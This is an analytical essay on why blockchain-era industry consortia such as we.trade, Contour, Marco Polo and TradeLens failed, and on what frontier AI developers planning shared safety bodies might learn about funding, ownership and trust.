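# Why shared industry infrastructure consortia fail and what AI labs should learn

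## What shared industry bodies are, and what AI developers propose to share

A consortium is a body that competing firms own or fund together to run something they all use. One example is SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. Between about 2016 and 2023, banks, insurers and shipping companies founded many new consortia, mostly to run a kind of shared database that was then new to business. Most of the best known of these have since closed.

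Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to build shared bodies too. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023 and funded by its members' fees, works on best practice, safety science and information sharing, according to its page *Our mission*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a self-regulatory body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Other proposals would have developers pool their accident reports, safety tests or records of computing power.

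### Why rivals build things together

The simplest reason for companies to share infrastructure is to avoid duplicating costs. Before a bank takes on a company as a client, it has to check who owns the company and where its money comes from, so a company with five banks goes through five such checks. Few banks win clients by being better at this paperwork, so a bank that shares the work gives up little advantage over its competitors.

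Records that do not match are a harder problem because no firm can fix them alone. *Success Factors for a Blockchain Consortium*, a class paper from MIT (Christory, Benhamed and colleagues, 2020), reports that the paperwork for one commodity trade typically runs to 36 originals and 240 copies, supplied by up to 27 parties. Each party keeps its own version. The buyer's bank and the seller's bank often compete, but they have to deal with each other for the trade to go through.

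One firm's failure can also harm all the others. An accident at one nuclear plant sends inspectors to every plant. In AI, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) may work on several companies' models, and after a disaster at one developer, regulators would crack down on the others, even the careful ones.

Firms also join for reasons that help the consortium less. Christory and colleagues list the wish to know what competitors are doing and the fear of missing out. A bank that joins to watch its rivals may pay its fee and attend meetings without ever moving any business onto the system.

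Rivals may leave a consortium even when it saves them money. Christory and colleagues cite work by Branstetter and Sakakibara on Japanese research consortia, which did better when members learned a lot from one another and competed little in the market afterwards. Where competition is fierce, members pass the savings on to customers through lower prices, get no return on what they put in, and leave. AI developers compete very fiercely, but the finding applies to them only in part. Their main gain from safety work would be a lower chance of a shared disaster, and they would keep that benefit even if competition lowered prices.

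### Four things a consortium can run

A transaction platform carries its members' live business, such as payment guarantees, invoices or insurance contracts. A bank can't use one alone, so the platform needs critical mass, the number of users beyond which joining is worthwhile for the next firm without a subsidy. Until then, someone has to fund the staff and servers, and if that funding stops, the platform shuts down.

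A technical standard is a written specification, for example of how to lay out an electronic invoice. It costs little to keep and can still be adopted after years without users. Standards fail when nobody follows them or when they contradict each other. Ledger technology had contradictory standards by 2020. The World Economic Forum's *Leaders Release Unprecedented Map of Blockchain Standards* (2020) describes overlaps, gaps and conflicts among the groups writing standards, and some work that had started too early to be useful.

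Information exchanges can start small, since two firms that swap warnings both gain. Their weakness is free-riding, in which a member reads what others share but contributes nothing. Members may also withhold information out of fear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants expect it to bring them penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. This decline is hard to see from outside because the meetings continue and the channel stays open.

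A rule-setting body decides what its members must do and may check that they do it. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. It is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its members. Such a body can fail even when it is fully funded and all its members take part, because they may write rules that are too weak to change anything or that weigh mainly on smaller competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already made the second complaint about the large American developers, accusing them of forming a "cartel" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

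Real bodies mix these functions, and the mix changes over time. R3 began on 15 September 2015 as a group in which nine large banks could learn about ledgers together, and 33 more banks joined within three months. Four years later it was a software business, and other consortia were building on its product, Corda. Christory and colleagues remark that the founders had not anticipated this. Voting rules designed for a study group may end up governing a software vendor.

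### What a shared ledger does

A shared ledger is a database copied among several firms and updated under common rules. Vendors often sold it as an "enterprise blockchain".

Suppose a buyer's bank wants to record a promise to pay a supplier. Its computer sends the proposed entry to other members' computers, which check it against agreed rules, such as whether the signature is genuine and whether the invoice matches the order. Certain computers then put the accepted entries in sequence and group them into a block, which each member adds to its own copy of the shared record. Each block also contains a hash of the previous block's contents, a short code that changes if those contents change. If a member edited an old entry, its hashes would no longer match those of the other members.

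Programs on the ledger, called smart contracts, can act on these entries. On Marco Polo, a network of more than thirty banks and companies, the system compared the purchase order, the invoice and the shipping data. If all three matched, the buyer's bank issued an irrevocable promise to pay, and the supplier could sell that promise to another bank to get cash early.

Only approved members can use a consortium's ledger, whereas anyone can join the network behind Bitcoin. The ledger can also make an entry visible only to the parties to a deal, so a bank does not have to reveal its clients to its rivals.

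Blockchain appealed to rival companies because every member held a copy of the record and none could alter it alone, so they could keep common books without trusting a central operator. The operator of a central database, the obvious alternative, could see every member's clients and prices, and could raise its fees once members depended on it. Early trials looked promising. In 2016 Barclays issued what Wass (2022), a reporter at S&P Global, calls the first letter of credit on a blockchain. A letter of credit is a bank's guarantee that an exporter will be paid. The transaction took less than four hours, while the paper version could take 20 days. In 2018 the World Trade Organization suggested that the technology might disrupt shipping and trade more than anything since the shipping container.

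But the ledger solved only part of its buyers' problem. With only a few known members running the machines, a majority can agree to rewrite old blocks, as Christory and colleagues point out. A ledger removes the need to trust a single bookkeeper, but members must still settle by contract who may join, which machines may write entries and when to update the software, as they would with an ordinary database. By 2022 several firms had gone back to something closer to an ordinary database. Wass describes how komgo, a platform for commodity trade, stopped offering its ledger-based letter of credit, partly because of cost, and how the fintech company MonetaGo judged a ledger too slow and expensive for a global service. The AI proposals do not depend on ledgers either, but like the earlier consortia, they require members to agree on how to govern what they share.

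### How many there were, and what became of them

Christory and colleagues write that the number of consortia rose from 1 in 2014 to 231 in 2020, and they credit the chart showing this to ESG Intelligence, a research firm that also worked on the World Economic Forum's map of standards. The chart's caption, however, says the figures are the number of consortia launched each year. Since the paper is dated 29 May 2020, that would mean 231 launches in five months, so the figures are much more likely to be a running total.

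That reading fits an earlier list from December 2016, carried by cryptonewz (2016), which had 25 consortia worldwide. Of these, 22 had begun that year and 13 were in financial services, and they averaged 25 members each. Growth from 25 to about 230 in three and a half years is believable, but the larger figure comes from one firm with unclear criteria for what counts as a consortium, so it is safest to read it as "a couple of hundred".

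Most of these consortia never handled much business. According to Christory and colleagues, only a handful of those with a concrete project were operating at full scale by spring 2020, and the others were still exploring, running pilots or inactive. The seven in the table are among those that got furthest.

| Consortium | Purpose | Launch | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3 | Ledger research for banks | September 2015 | Turned into a software business |
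| B3i | Insurance and reinsurance contracts | 2016 | Insolvent, July 2022 |
| Marco Polo | Trade finance | 2017 | Shelved its ledger-based payment product in 2022; insolvent in 2023 |
| we.trade | Trade between small European firms | 2018 | Announced its closure in May 2022 |
| TradeLens | Container shipping records | 2018 | Announced its closure in November 2022; offline in early 2023 |
| komgo | Commodity trade finance | December 2018 | Had dropped its ledger-based letter of credit by October 2022; carried on with other technology |
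| Contour | Letters of credit | 2020, after trials as Voltron | Closed in 2023 |

Five of the seven shut within about eighteen months of one another. The two that survived had each moved away from the original plan.

### What AI developers would share

Nearly all the consortia in the table ran transaction platforms. The AI proposals are for information exchanges and rule-setting bodies, where no member earns a fee each time someone uses the system. This limits how much AI labs can learn from the distributed-ledger consortia. An AI body can do useful work with three members, which we.trade could not, but it will probably never be able to fund itself from customer payments.

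An incident database collects reports of harms, failures or near misses involving AI systems. Developers would submit most reports, though users and outside researchers see failures that developers miss. Who receives the reports depends on the design, and the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two arrangements that people often confuse. In incident reporting, a company notifies a government authority after an event crosses a defined threshold, generally because the law requires it, and the information flows one way. In information sharing, companies, researchers and governments exchange information voluntarily and continuously. Near misses mostly fall below a legal threshold, so the Forum would leave them to the voluntary channel. It also warns against combining the two carelessly, because companies will contribute less if they expect a voluntary contribution to trigger a legal duty. A related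 body, the threat exchange, is a closed channel in which firms share information on vulnerabilities, attackers and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's members have had one since they signed an agreement in March 2025.

In a joint evaluation pool, several developers share tests, test data, staff or model access to measure the safety of models. In the modest version, each developer contributes tests it has written and uses everyone else's. This was part of what the Forum's founders intended in 2023, when their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, included advancing technical evaluations and benchmarks. The members have since made a start. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* mentions test datasets on cyber and biological risks, which the Forum developed with the help of its information-sharing agreement. The ambitious version is a common testing organisation. Developers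 would give it money, computing power and access to unreleased models, and it would report results to them and perhaps to governments or the public. According to The Straits Times, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for an American body to test the most powerful systems before release, with funding "likely mostly" from industry. Once test results decide whether a model may be sold, the pool has become a rule-setting body, and its members will fight over the tests because their sales depend on them.

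A compute registry is a record of who holds large amounts of AI computing power or uses it for large training runs. Chip makers could report their sales, data-centre companies the machines they operate, and developers their biggest training runs. The natural recipient is a government office, because competitors could use the entries to learn about each other's plans. The registry is the most lopsided of the proposals, because contributors hand over sensitive information and get, at best, some assurance that nobody is training a dangerous model in secret. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large computing clusters and training runs to the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

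### The decisions a founder has to make

Funding comes first, because a shared body that cannot pay its staff will not last. Its founders have to know who will cover the costs before it is useful to its members, and for how many years. Ownership comes next, since whoever pays tends to want shares. Contour was a company with shareholders, Marco Polo was a distributed network, and a non-profit like the Frontier Model Forum has no shares to give out. Each form gives latecomers a different reason to trust the founders or to stay away.

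Next, the founder has to settle what each member must contribute and what happens to a member that takes without contributing. Voting rules come after that, and the evidence on them is mixed. Christory and colleagues found some successful consortia in which the biggest companies did not dictate, and others that succeeded partly because of a powerful member. A founder should at least know in advance how the members will decide on a new round of funding, which we.trade's shareholders could not agree on.

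Legality comes last in this order only because a competition lawyer cannot say much until the other questions have been answered in writing. Competition law still applies to rivals who meet to discuss safety, and what they may lawfully agree depends on who belongs to the body, what members exchange and what they can forbid each other to do.

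## Paying for a shared system until enough members use it

A transaction platform costs almost as much to run with ten members as with a hundred. It needs software, security reviews and a legal rulebook before the first trade, and its operator has to pay staff every month after that. Income comes much later, because a trade can go through the platform only if both sides have joined.

### How usefulness grows with membership

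Suppose that 100 banks each take part in 10,000 trades a year. Each trade involves two banks, so there are 500,000 trades in all. If a share s of the banks has joined a platform and banks pair up at random, the buyer's bank and the seller's bank each have a chance s of being a member, so both are members in about s² of all trades. The table adds a hypothetical running cost of €5 million a year.

| Banks that have joined | Share of trades that can use the platform | Trades a year | Running cost per trade |
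|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.4% | 7,200 | €694 |
| 50% | 25% | 125,000 | €40 |
| 90% | 81% | 405,000 | €12 |

A bank deciding whether to join can count itself as a member, so it could use the platform for a share s of its trades, where s is the share of banks that are members. If each of those trades saves it €30 and connecting its systems costs €150,000 a year, it has to move 5,000 trades a year to break even. For a bank that makes 10,000 trades a year, the critical mass is therefore half of all banks, and any fee would raise it.

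Until then the members lose money, and for a while their combined loss grows as they recruit. At 12% membership each bank saves €36,000 and spends €150,000, so the twelve banks' combined loss is about €1.4 million a year. At 25% each bank's loss falls to €75,000, but the total for all 25 rises to almost €1.9 million. Owners who budgeted for the first year's loss will have to find more money while the platform seems to be succeeding.

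Banks that finance the same commodity deal mostly with each other, so a platform built for them can reach critical mass with few members. Ledger Insights, a news site on business uses of blockchain, gives this as one reason komgo survived. Komgo started in oil trading, alongside a sister network that supplied it with digital records.

Letters of credit are a harder case because companies need them mainly when their banks have no relationship with each other, such as a global bank and a local bank in Vietnam. A network of global banks is therefore of limited use, as DigFin's *Digitizing trade finance in the post-Contour world* (2024) explains. The buyer and seller also have to join. If half of all banks and half of all companies had joined independently, all four parties would be on the platform in only about 6% of trades.

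### Four platforms whose owners stopped paying

we.trade grew out of a 2017 project among nine banks. It served small European firms that trade on open account, which means that the seller ships the goods first and the buyer pays later. In its first trades, in 2018, ten companies dealt through four banks, typically for less than £50,000 a time, according to Euromoney's *Trade finance*. Twelve European banks came to own it, among them Deutsche Bank, HSBC, Santander and UBS.

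We.trade planned to raise €15 million in 2020, according to Ledger Insights' *Blockchain trade finance platform we.trade makes lay offs*. Many of its owners declined to reinvest, and an expected €2–3 million from the credit insurer Euler Hermes never arrived. A source close to the company says in GTR's *we.trade calls it quits after running out of cash* that we.trade had appointed a liquidator before IBM, which had built the platform, took a 7% stake and let the company postpone some payments. We.trade still dismissed about half its staff in June 2020. It lost €8 million in 2020 on revenue of €4 million, according to Ledger Insights' *HSBC, SocGen, IBM backed blockchain company We.Trade starts insolvency procedure*.

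We.trade's last funding round, in January 2021, raised €5.5 million. Six of the twelve banks put in €3 million, and CRIF, a credit information company, put in the rest. In *Blockchain platform we.trade refills its coffers, CEO departs*, an article in the trade finance magazine GTR, chairman Omer Ahsan said the platform had handled 500 real transactions, which he called "a very decent number". That is about 23 a month since it opened for business in March 2019. The money lasted sixteen months. Patel and Mendes (2022) count sixteen investors over five rounds but don't give the total invested. Contour bought the rulebook and other legal documents in September 2022, according to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2022).

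Five insurers and reinsurers (firms that insure insurers) started B3i in October 2016 to put their contracts with each other on a shared ledger. They were Aegon, Allianz, Munich Re, Swiss Re and Zurich. Ten more companies joined in 2017, and by 2020 the venture had about twenty investors, including Africa Re and China Pacific Insurance. It filed for insolvency in July 2022 after "unsuccessful funding rounds" (Intelligent Insurer, *Blockchain consortium B3i forced to shut down after major re/insurers pull plug*, 2022). Its directors said they had consulted the shareholders and found too little support to go on. John Dacey, Swiss Re's chief financial officer, said in Insurance Journal that demand had not produced enough volume. Neither publication reports how much B3i raised or what happened to its software.

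Marco Polo belonged to a software company originally called TradeIX. ING and BNP Paribas had invested in the company, but its largest shareholders were not banks. FinTech Futures' *Blockchain trade finance firm Marco Polo reportedly enters insolvency* puts the company's accumulated losses at $85 million in 2021. It lost $17.9 million that year on revenue of $5.2 million, according to The Currency, an Irish business publication.

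After shelving its ledger-based payment product, Marco Polo built a new one for North American retailers and their suppliers. It raised $6 million in bridging finance to last until a larger round closed, and negotiated a $12 million deal with Bank of America. The bank withdrew in late January 2023, after several other blockchain ventures had collapsed, according to GTR's *Marco Polo brings in liquidators as funds run dry*. That month the company lost €1.2 million on revenue of €96,000. In February the Irish High Court appointed provisional liquidators to the company, which had debts of €5.2 million, according to The Irish Times' *Provisional liquidators appointed to software firm with €5.2m debts* (2023). An investment bank had valued it at $150 million twelve weeks earlier. By September it had a successor, Kanexa, whose customers included Bank of America, according to GTR's *Marco Polo Network*.

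Contour looked the healthiest of the four. Nine banks, including HSBC, Citi and BNP Paribas, owned shares in it, as did R3, the consultancy Bain and others. It had cut the average time to process a letter of credit from ten days to less than one. When it raised an unspecified sum in June 2021, thirteen institutions were using it with customers in 25 countries, according to an announcement in Treasury Today (2021). By 2023 it had 22 member banks, but a source told Ledger Insights that it handled only 60 to 70 transactions a month, about three per bank.

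That year Contour asked for enough money to last two more years. By late September, some of its owners had refused and none would lead the funding round, according to GTR's *Contour to shut down as bank shareholders pull funding*. Its chief executive, Carl Wegner, closed it in November while it still had cash, so that it could pay everyone it owed.

Contour's software has survived under two new owners, but most of the network that the banks built around it has not. Xalts, a young fintech company, bought Contour in early 2024 for a price in the high single-digit millions, in cash and shares, according to Ledger Insights' *Tokenization firm Xalts acquires Contour trade blockchain*. In October 2025 Xalts sold it to XDC Ventures, the investment arm of a blockchain company. XDC's co-founder, Ritesh Kakkad, said in GTR's *XDC Ventures to “re-energise” Contour after Xalts sale* that Xalts had shrunk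 Contour by almost 90% and that most of its thirty or more agreements were inactive, though DBS and Bangkok Bank still used it. Xalts said it had added clients, including the Japanese bank MUFG, but GTR had already reported MUFG joining in August 2023, before Contour closed. Kakkad's account of the inactive agreements is more believable, because he had just bought the business and had reason to praise it.

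### What insiders blamed, and what outsiders added

we.trade's closing statement, which Wass quotes, said that transactions had grown every month but too slowly to create the network effect the company needed. Its owners have added little. HSBC and the other shareholders declined to tell Wass why it had failed.

David Sutter, Marco Polo's product chief, said the company had designed its payment product with banks to solve the banks' problems, and that the banks' corporate customers did not want it. Swiss Re's chief executive, Christian Mumenthaler, had a similar complaint about B3i, which digitised the contract between insurer and reinsurer but left out the original policy. Most of the savings depended on digitising both, but every insurer would have had to change its IT systems to include the policy.

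Contour's insiders disagree about how close it came to succeeding. Wegner told GTR that with one more year it would have connected four or five more banks' internal systems, and that those banks would then have used it by default. Duncan Wong, whose company wrote Contour's application, told DigFin that banks had digitised the paperwork but still carried out the transactions over SWIFT. If Wong is right, another year of recruiting would not have been enough.

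Managers in these accounts tend to blame impatient owners, while owners tend to blame weak demand. Transaction counts can't show who is right, because a good platform and a bad one both have few transactions below critical mass. It is more useful to look only at trades whose parties have all joined and measure the share that goes through the platform. If members avoid the system even when everyone they need is already on it, adding members will not help. A founder can start collecting this figure in the first month.

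Consultants and vendors offered further explanations after the closures. Alisa DiCaprio, then chief economist at R3, argued in TXF's *In the leafy month of June* (2022) that banks earn too little from small firms and that replacing old bank systems costs too much. Both points are plausible, but R3 sold the ledger software that Marco Polo and Contour used, so it had a reason to blame something other than the software. Ledger Insights thought Contour had come too early and suggested it might have been viable in 2025 at the earliest. Only 2.1% of bills of lading, the shipping documents on which letters of credit depend, were electronic in 2022.

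### Why owners wait for each other

If ten banks own a platform that needs €5 million to survive, and each would gain €1 million if it did, the group should pay. But a bank could refuse and still get its €1 million if the other nine covered the bill, or pay its €500,000 share and lose it if too few others paid. Paying makes sense for a bank only if it expects its own share to decide whether the platform survives.

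Contour's pricing made this worse. To attract small banks, it let them join without investing and charged every bank in a country the same price. Wegner was proud of this, with some reason, since a platform for letters of credit needs small local banks. But it meant that investing gave a bank only one advantage over other customers, a share of future profits. Those profits were never likely to be large, because the founders had designed Contour as a utility. Owners that are also customers want low fees, which reduce profits further.

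Banks can also pay for a system and still wait to use it, because a bank that connects later finds more partners on the platform and knows more about whether it will last. Many banks also hedged by backing more than one platform. HSBC held stakes in both we.trade and Contour, and BNP Paribas backed Contour, Marco Polo and komgo. Hedging was prudent for each bank but bad for the networks. Suppose each trade involves two banks chosen at random, and both must be on the same platform. If 60% of banks join one platform, 36% of trades can use it. If the same banks split evenly among three platforms that do not connect, only 12% of trades can use any of them.

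Departments within a bank may also disagree about whether to keep funding a shared system. Contour's board members came largely from the departments that used it, and they wanted to keep it running. According to DigFin, the banks' investment teams refused to provide the money. Joshua Kroeker, who helped create Contour at HSBC and later ran its products, said that a bank can be patient but the people in it change jobs.

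### Warning signs before the closures

Outsiders could learn very little from pilots about how widely a system would be used. More than 80 banks and companies tested Contour before it opened, but eight months after opening, only thirteen institutions were using it with customers. Wegner himself later said that proofs of concept always succeed, and that a tenth or hundredth transaction would be more impressive.

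Growth rates could also mislead. When asked, we.trade could not say how many transactions it had handled, but it told GTR that they had grown by an average of 38% a month throughout 2019. At that rate, monthly volume in December would be about 35 times what it was in January. Since the total had reached only 500 by January 2021, the platform must have started from a handful of trades.

Another sign was that owners put in money but moved little business onto the platforms. By mid-2020 only two of we.trade's twelve owner banks had fully deployed it, so just one of the 66 possible pairs of owner banks had a full connection at both ends. The delay was due partly to reluctance and partly to the banks' security and compliance checks, which the platform did not satisfy until that spring. At Contour, one founding bank took more than two years to start using the system it partly owned.

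Two of the consortia received rescue funding before they closed. IBM intervened at we.trade two years before it closed, and Marco Polo received bridging finance about eight weeks before its closure. Contour had no such rescue, and its 2021 announcement included supportive statements from three of its owners, BNP Paribas, HSBC and SEB. B3i is harder to judge because Swiss Re commented on weak volumes only after the insolvency filing.

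In June 2020, GTR reported we.trade's lost funding and job cuts in *Blockchain platform we.trade cuts jobs following funding slowdown*. Yet a bank that used the platform without owning shares told TXF that the insolvency two years later surprised it. The bank had worked hard to persuade its own executives to adopt the system. A consortium that wants members to take such a risk should regularly tell them how many firms use the system more than once and how many months of cash it has left.

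### Ways to pay, and what each does to incentives

B3i, Contour and we.trade got most of their funding from member equity, the sale of shares to the firms that will use the system. Member equity raises money before there are any customers and gives the owners a reason to want the system to succeed. But members have to agree on who pays in every new round, and shareholders can usually refuse. Annual dues, such as those that fund the Frontier Model Forum, require the same agreement every year, though for smaller amounts.

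Outside investors may not keep a consortium funded until enough members use it. In 2022, Marco Polo's Sutter argued in *Trade’s blockchain proponents face reality check as hype fades* that bank-owned consortia are cost centres whose owners sometimes look only one budget cycle ahead, while his own shareholders kept investing. Marco Polo was insolvent by February 2023. Contour sought venture capital too late. Wegner pitched it to 170 venture funds and family offices, which wanted to know who the founder and lead investor were, and it had neither. A consortium that may later need outside capital should plan its ownership for that from the start.

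Usage fees charge those who benefit and show whether anyone values the service. But they bring in almost nothing at the start, and a fee high enough to cover the costs would drive away the first users, as the €694 in the table suggests. we.trade's 2020 revenue equaled €8,000 for every trade in its history, so most of it must have come from sources other than trade fees. Banks paid to license the platform, and some of the licensees were affiliates of its owners.

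A grant can cover the years before enough members use the system, because the donor expects no return. But the managers then have to please a donor who may want different things from the users, and the funding gap returns if the grant ends too early. Public money has similar drawbacks, since a new government may cancel the programme, and the government may also want to see the data. Grants and public money both suit consortia whose work greatly benefits people outside the membership, as AI safety work would.

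A levy charges every firm in an industry, usually in proportion to its size, which removes the advantage of waiting. Documentary Credit World's *Contour Latest TF Platform to Cease Operations* (2023) quotes the consultant Pavel Andrle, who thought firms would probably have to share the costs and risks of such systems more equally. But someone has to be able to compel payment. American brokers pay FINRA because the law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, whereas no one could have made a bank pay for Contour. Firms must also keep paying a levy when the service is poor, so the people who run the service feel less pressure to improve it.

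If no one can force firms to pay, the founders can make their commitments depend on each other's. Each firm signs a contract to fund the platform for, say, five years and to connect its systems by a fixed date, but the contract takes effect only when firms that handle half the market's trades have signed, so no firm risks paying alone. A firm may still hold out in the hope that the others will reach the threshold without it, which is a reason to charge latecomers more.

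Such a contract should also let the owners stop paying. If the banks had committed five years of money to Marco Polo's first product, they might have lost more on something that companies did not want. One way to limit that risk is to release each year's money only if members send an agreed share of their eligible trades through the platform. This protects a useful system that is slow to gain users from one bad budget year, and it lets the owners stop funding a system that their own staff avoid.

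## Choosing founders and owners that rivals will accept

A company may refuse to join a shared platform because a competitor owns it, even if the platform is cheap and useful. Such an owner is a dominant member, meaning that its size, ownership or technology lets it steer a shared body against the wishes of others. But a large founder also brings money, and often enough business of its own to make the platform useful from the first day. The Danish carrier Maersk was such a founder of TradeLens, a shared ledger for container shipping.

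### TradeLens and the other carriers

More than 40 organisations may exchange documents about a single container shipment by email, fax and post. *Managing a blockchain-based platform ecosystem for industry-wide adoption* (Jovanovic, Kostić and colleagues, 2022) quotes a manager at the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev on what this costs. Some customs offices accept only stamps in black ink. If the stamp is blue, they hold the container, and the brewer pays $150 a day for storage until a new document arrives by post.

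In January 2018 Maersk, then the world's largest container carrier, announced a joint venture with IBM to put these records on a shared ledger. Maersk was to own 51% of it and IBM 49%.

Other carriers did not want to give their data to a company that Maersk controlled. Hapag-Lloyd's chief executive, Rolf Habben Jansen, said that year that the technology might well be good, but that a platform could not serve the whole industry while two companies controlled it. By August, Maersk and IBM had dropped the joint venture. They launched TradeLens under a contract between IBM and GTD Solution, a Maersk subsidiary, so the same two companies still ran it. Marvin Erdly, the head of TradeLens, admitted that without the other carriers "we don't have a product".

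Maersk tried to show that GTD Solution was independent. GTD had its own staff and computer systems and offered every carrier the same terms it offered Maersk. An advisory board of customers advised on data standards and what to build next. Each carrier could help run the ledger, which showed customer information only to the carriers involved in a shipment.

Most of the large carriers eventually agreed to join TradeLens in 2019. Zim joined in April, MSC and CMA CGM in May, and Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express in July, according to FreightWaves' *TradeLens global data-sharing platform shuttering*. Of the six largest carriers, only China's COSCO stayed out. The carriers still had to connect their systems, which MSC and CMA CGM finished doing in October 2020, seventeen months after joining. The two had also filed an agreement with the US shipping regulator to satisfy competition law.

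By November 2022, TradeLens had more than 300 members and carried information on over 65% of container trade, according to GTR's *Maersk and IBM pull the plug on TradeLens*. On 29 November, Maersk and IBM announced they would close it. Rotem Hershko, Maersk's head of business platforms, blamed a lack of "full global industry collaboration" and said TradeLens could not meet its financial targets as an independent business. Two people at other companies told GTR the news shocked them because Maersk's involvement had made the project look stable.

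### A favourable study from the year of the closure

Jovanovic and colleagues published a study of TradeLens in the year that Maersk and IBM announced its closure. They asked what persuades firms to join a platform that a competitor started, and they drew on company documents, industry conferences and 24 interviews conducted between February 2018 and September 2021. They concluded that the separate operating company, the advisory board, shared control of the ledger and support for connecting old systems had all helped Maersk and IBM manage TradeLens effectively.

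The choice of interviewees favoured that conclusion. Ten of the 24 interviews were with people at Maersk, its subsidiaries or IBM. Only two were with rival carriers, MSC and Pacific International Lines, and both had joined. Jovanovic and colleagues chose only partner firms that were already in the process of joining, so a carrier that had looked at the advisory board and decided against joining would not have appeared in the study.

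The interviews suggest another reason the carriers joined. An IBM consultant said that Maersk's own data covered nearly 20% of the world's containers, which made TradeLens useful to ports and exporters before any other carrier arrived. Once a carrier's customers were using the platform, the carrier had a commercial reason to join, whatever it thought of the advisory board. The study can't separate the two effects.

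TradeLens closed even though most of the large carriers had joined, so membership is a poor measure of success, and the closure does not prove that the governance was bad. Revenue was the weaker point, and the study covers it only briefly. TradeLens's managers expected applications sold on top of the platform to eventually become their main source of income, but at the time of the study there were three, all written by TradeLens itself.

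### Whether distrust closed TradeLens

Hershko's statement fits two explanations of the failure. Rivals may never have trusted a Maersk platform enough to commit to it, or they may have joined but customers still wouldn't pay enough to cover its costs.

The missing carriers may have reduced what TradeLens could charge, even though most of the large ones had joined, because an exporter that still has to run its old process will pay much less for a new one. Anheuser-Busch InBev, for example, ships more than 250,000 containers a year. If it used carriers in the same proportions as the rest of world trade, Maersk's data alone would have covered about 50,000 of them. At 65% coverage, TradeLens would have tracked about 162,000, leaving the brewer's staff to track the other 88,000 the old way.

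Still, distrust can explain only part of this gap. MSC and CMA CGM joined sixteen months after the joint venture was announced, and Maersk's ownership was a large part of the reason for the delay. The next seventeen months went mostly on technical work, which a neutral owner would have faced too. COSCO had its own platform to promote and might have stayed out of TradeLens under any owner. Maersk's control probably made TradeLens slower and more expensive to build, but the more direct cause of the closure was that too few customers paid for it. FreightWaves and GTR give no revenue figures, so this is a judgement. The bank-owned platforms Contour and we.trade support it, because both ran out of money without having a single dominant owner.

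Ownership mattered again when TradeLens ended, because the other carriers held no shares and Maersk and IBM could close the platform without their consent. Hershko said Maersk would build on what TradeLens had achieved in its own digital services. MSC and CMA CGM had spent well over a year connecting to a system that then shut down, while their largest competitor kept the experience. A founder who wants rivals to invest in connecting should guarantee them by contract a long notice period and the right to take over the software if the founder leaves.

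### Two shipping bodies with other owners

The Global Shipping Business Network (GSBN) was TradeLens's main competitor. Carriers and port operators announced it in November 2018, with COSCO as the leading backer. CMA CGM and Hapag-Lloyd signed up to it in July 2019, within weeks of joining TradeLens, much as banks had backed several trade finance platforms at once. GSBN became a non-profit company in Hong Kong in 2021, with eight shareholders. Its first service let importers collect cargo from Chinese ports without paper.

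GSBN outlived TradeLens, but its wider ownership did not bring in the whole industry. Three of its eight shareholders belonged to the COSCO group, and neither Maersk nor MSC held shares. Founders who count shareholders without checking who controls them may overestimate a consortium's neutrality. GSBN's main advantage was probably that its owners ran many of the ports where its first service operated.

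The Digital Container Shipping Association (DCSA) had far less trouble attracting rivals. Nine of the ten largest carriers set it up as a non-profit, and Maersk and MSC both belonged from the start. It writes standards and does not run a platform. As an example of why carriers needed it, its chairman, who was also MSC's digital chief, told Jovanovic and colleagues that a vessel a carrier reports as arrived may be at its berth, waiting outside the port, or in the mouth of a river twelve hours away.

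A carrier can adopt DCSA's common definition of "arrived" without showing its competitors any data, so it has little to fear from Maersk's size. That makes DCSA easier to join than TradeLens, but DCSA also does less, since an exporter can't use a definition to find its container. In February 2023, shortly before TradeLens went offline, DCSA's nine members promised to issue all their bills of lading electronically by 2030. They may miss that date, but no single member can end the effort by withdrawing its money.

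AI developers could divide the work in the same way. A neutral body could publish a common format for incident reports before developers agree on who should hold the reports.

### Libra and the partners who left

Facebook went further than Maersk in giving up formal control, and its project failed sooner. In June 2019 it announced Libra, a digital currency that people could send each other by phone. An association in Geneva would run it, with 28 founding members including Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Uber. The rules limited each member to one vote or 1% of the total, whichever was larger. Facebook also put its payment service in a separate subsidiary, Calibra, to keep payment data apart from its social network.

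Politicians still treated Libra as Facebook's currency. Facebook's staff had designed it, and the founding document gave the company a leading role until the end of 2019. Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Facebook to stop work in July. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said in September that he could not allow Libra in Europe. On 8 October two US senators, Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown, warned the heads of Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that joining would bring closer scrutiny of all their payment business, including the parts unrelated to Libra.

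Before the remaining 21 members signed the charter on 14 October, Libra lost most of the companies that knew how to run a payment network. PayPal left on 4 October, followed by Visa, Mastercard, Stripe, eBay and Mercado Pago on 11 October, and then Booking Holdings.

In 2020 the association replaced its plan for a single world currency with coins tied to national currencies, and renamed itself Diem. It moved to the United States in 2021 to seek approval there. In January 2022 it sold its technology to Silvergate, a California bank, for about $182 million in cash and shares. Diem's chief executive, Stuart Levey, said talks with federal regulators had made clear that the project could not go ahead. Silvergate wrote off the technology within a year.

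The departing members left because the association put their existing businesses at risk. Facebook had not outvoted any of them. Facebook's reputation was not the only problem, since any group of large companies issuing a world currency would have worried central banks. But equal votes did not protect the other members from Facebook's disputes with governments. Before joining a shared body, a company should therefore ask which of the founders' disputes it could be drawn into.

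### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

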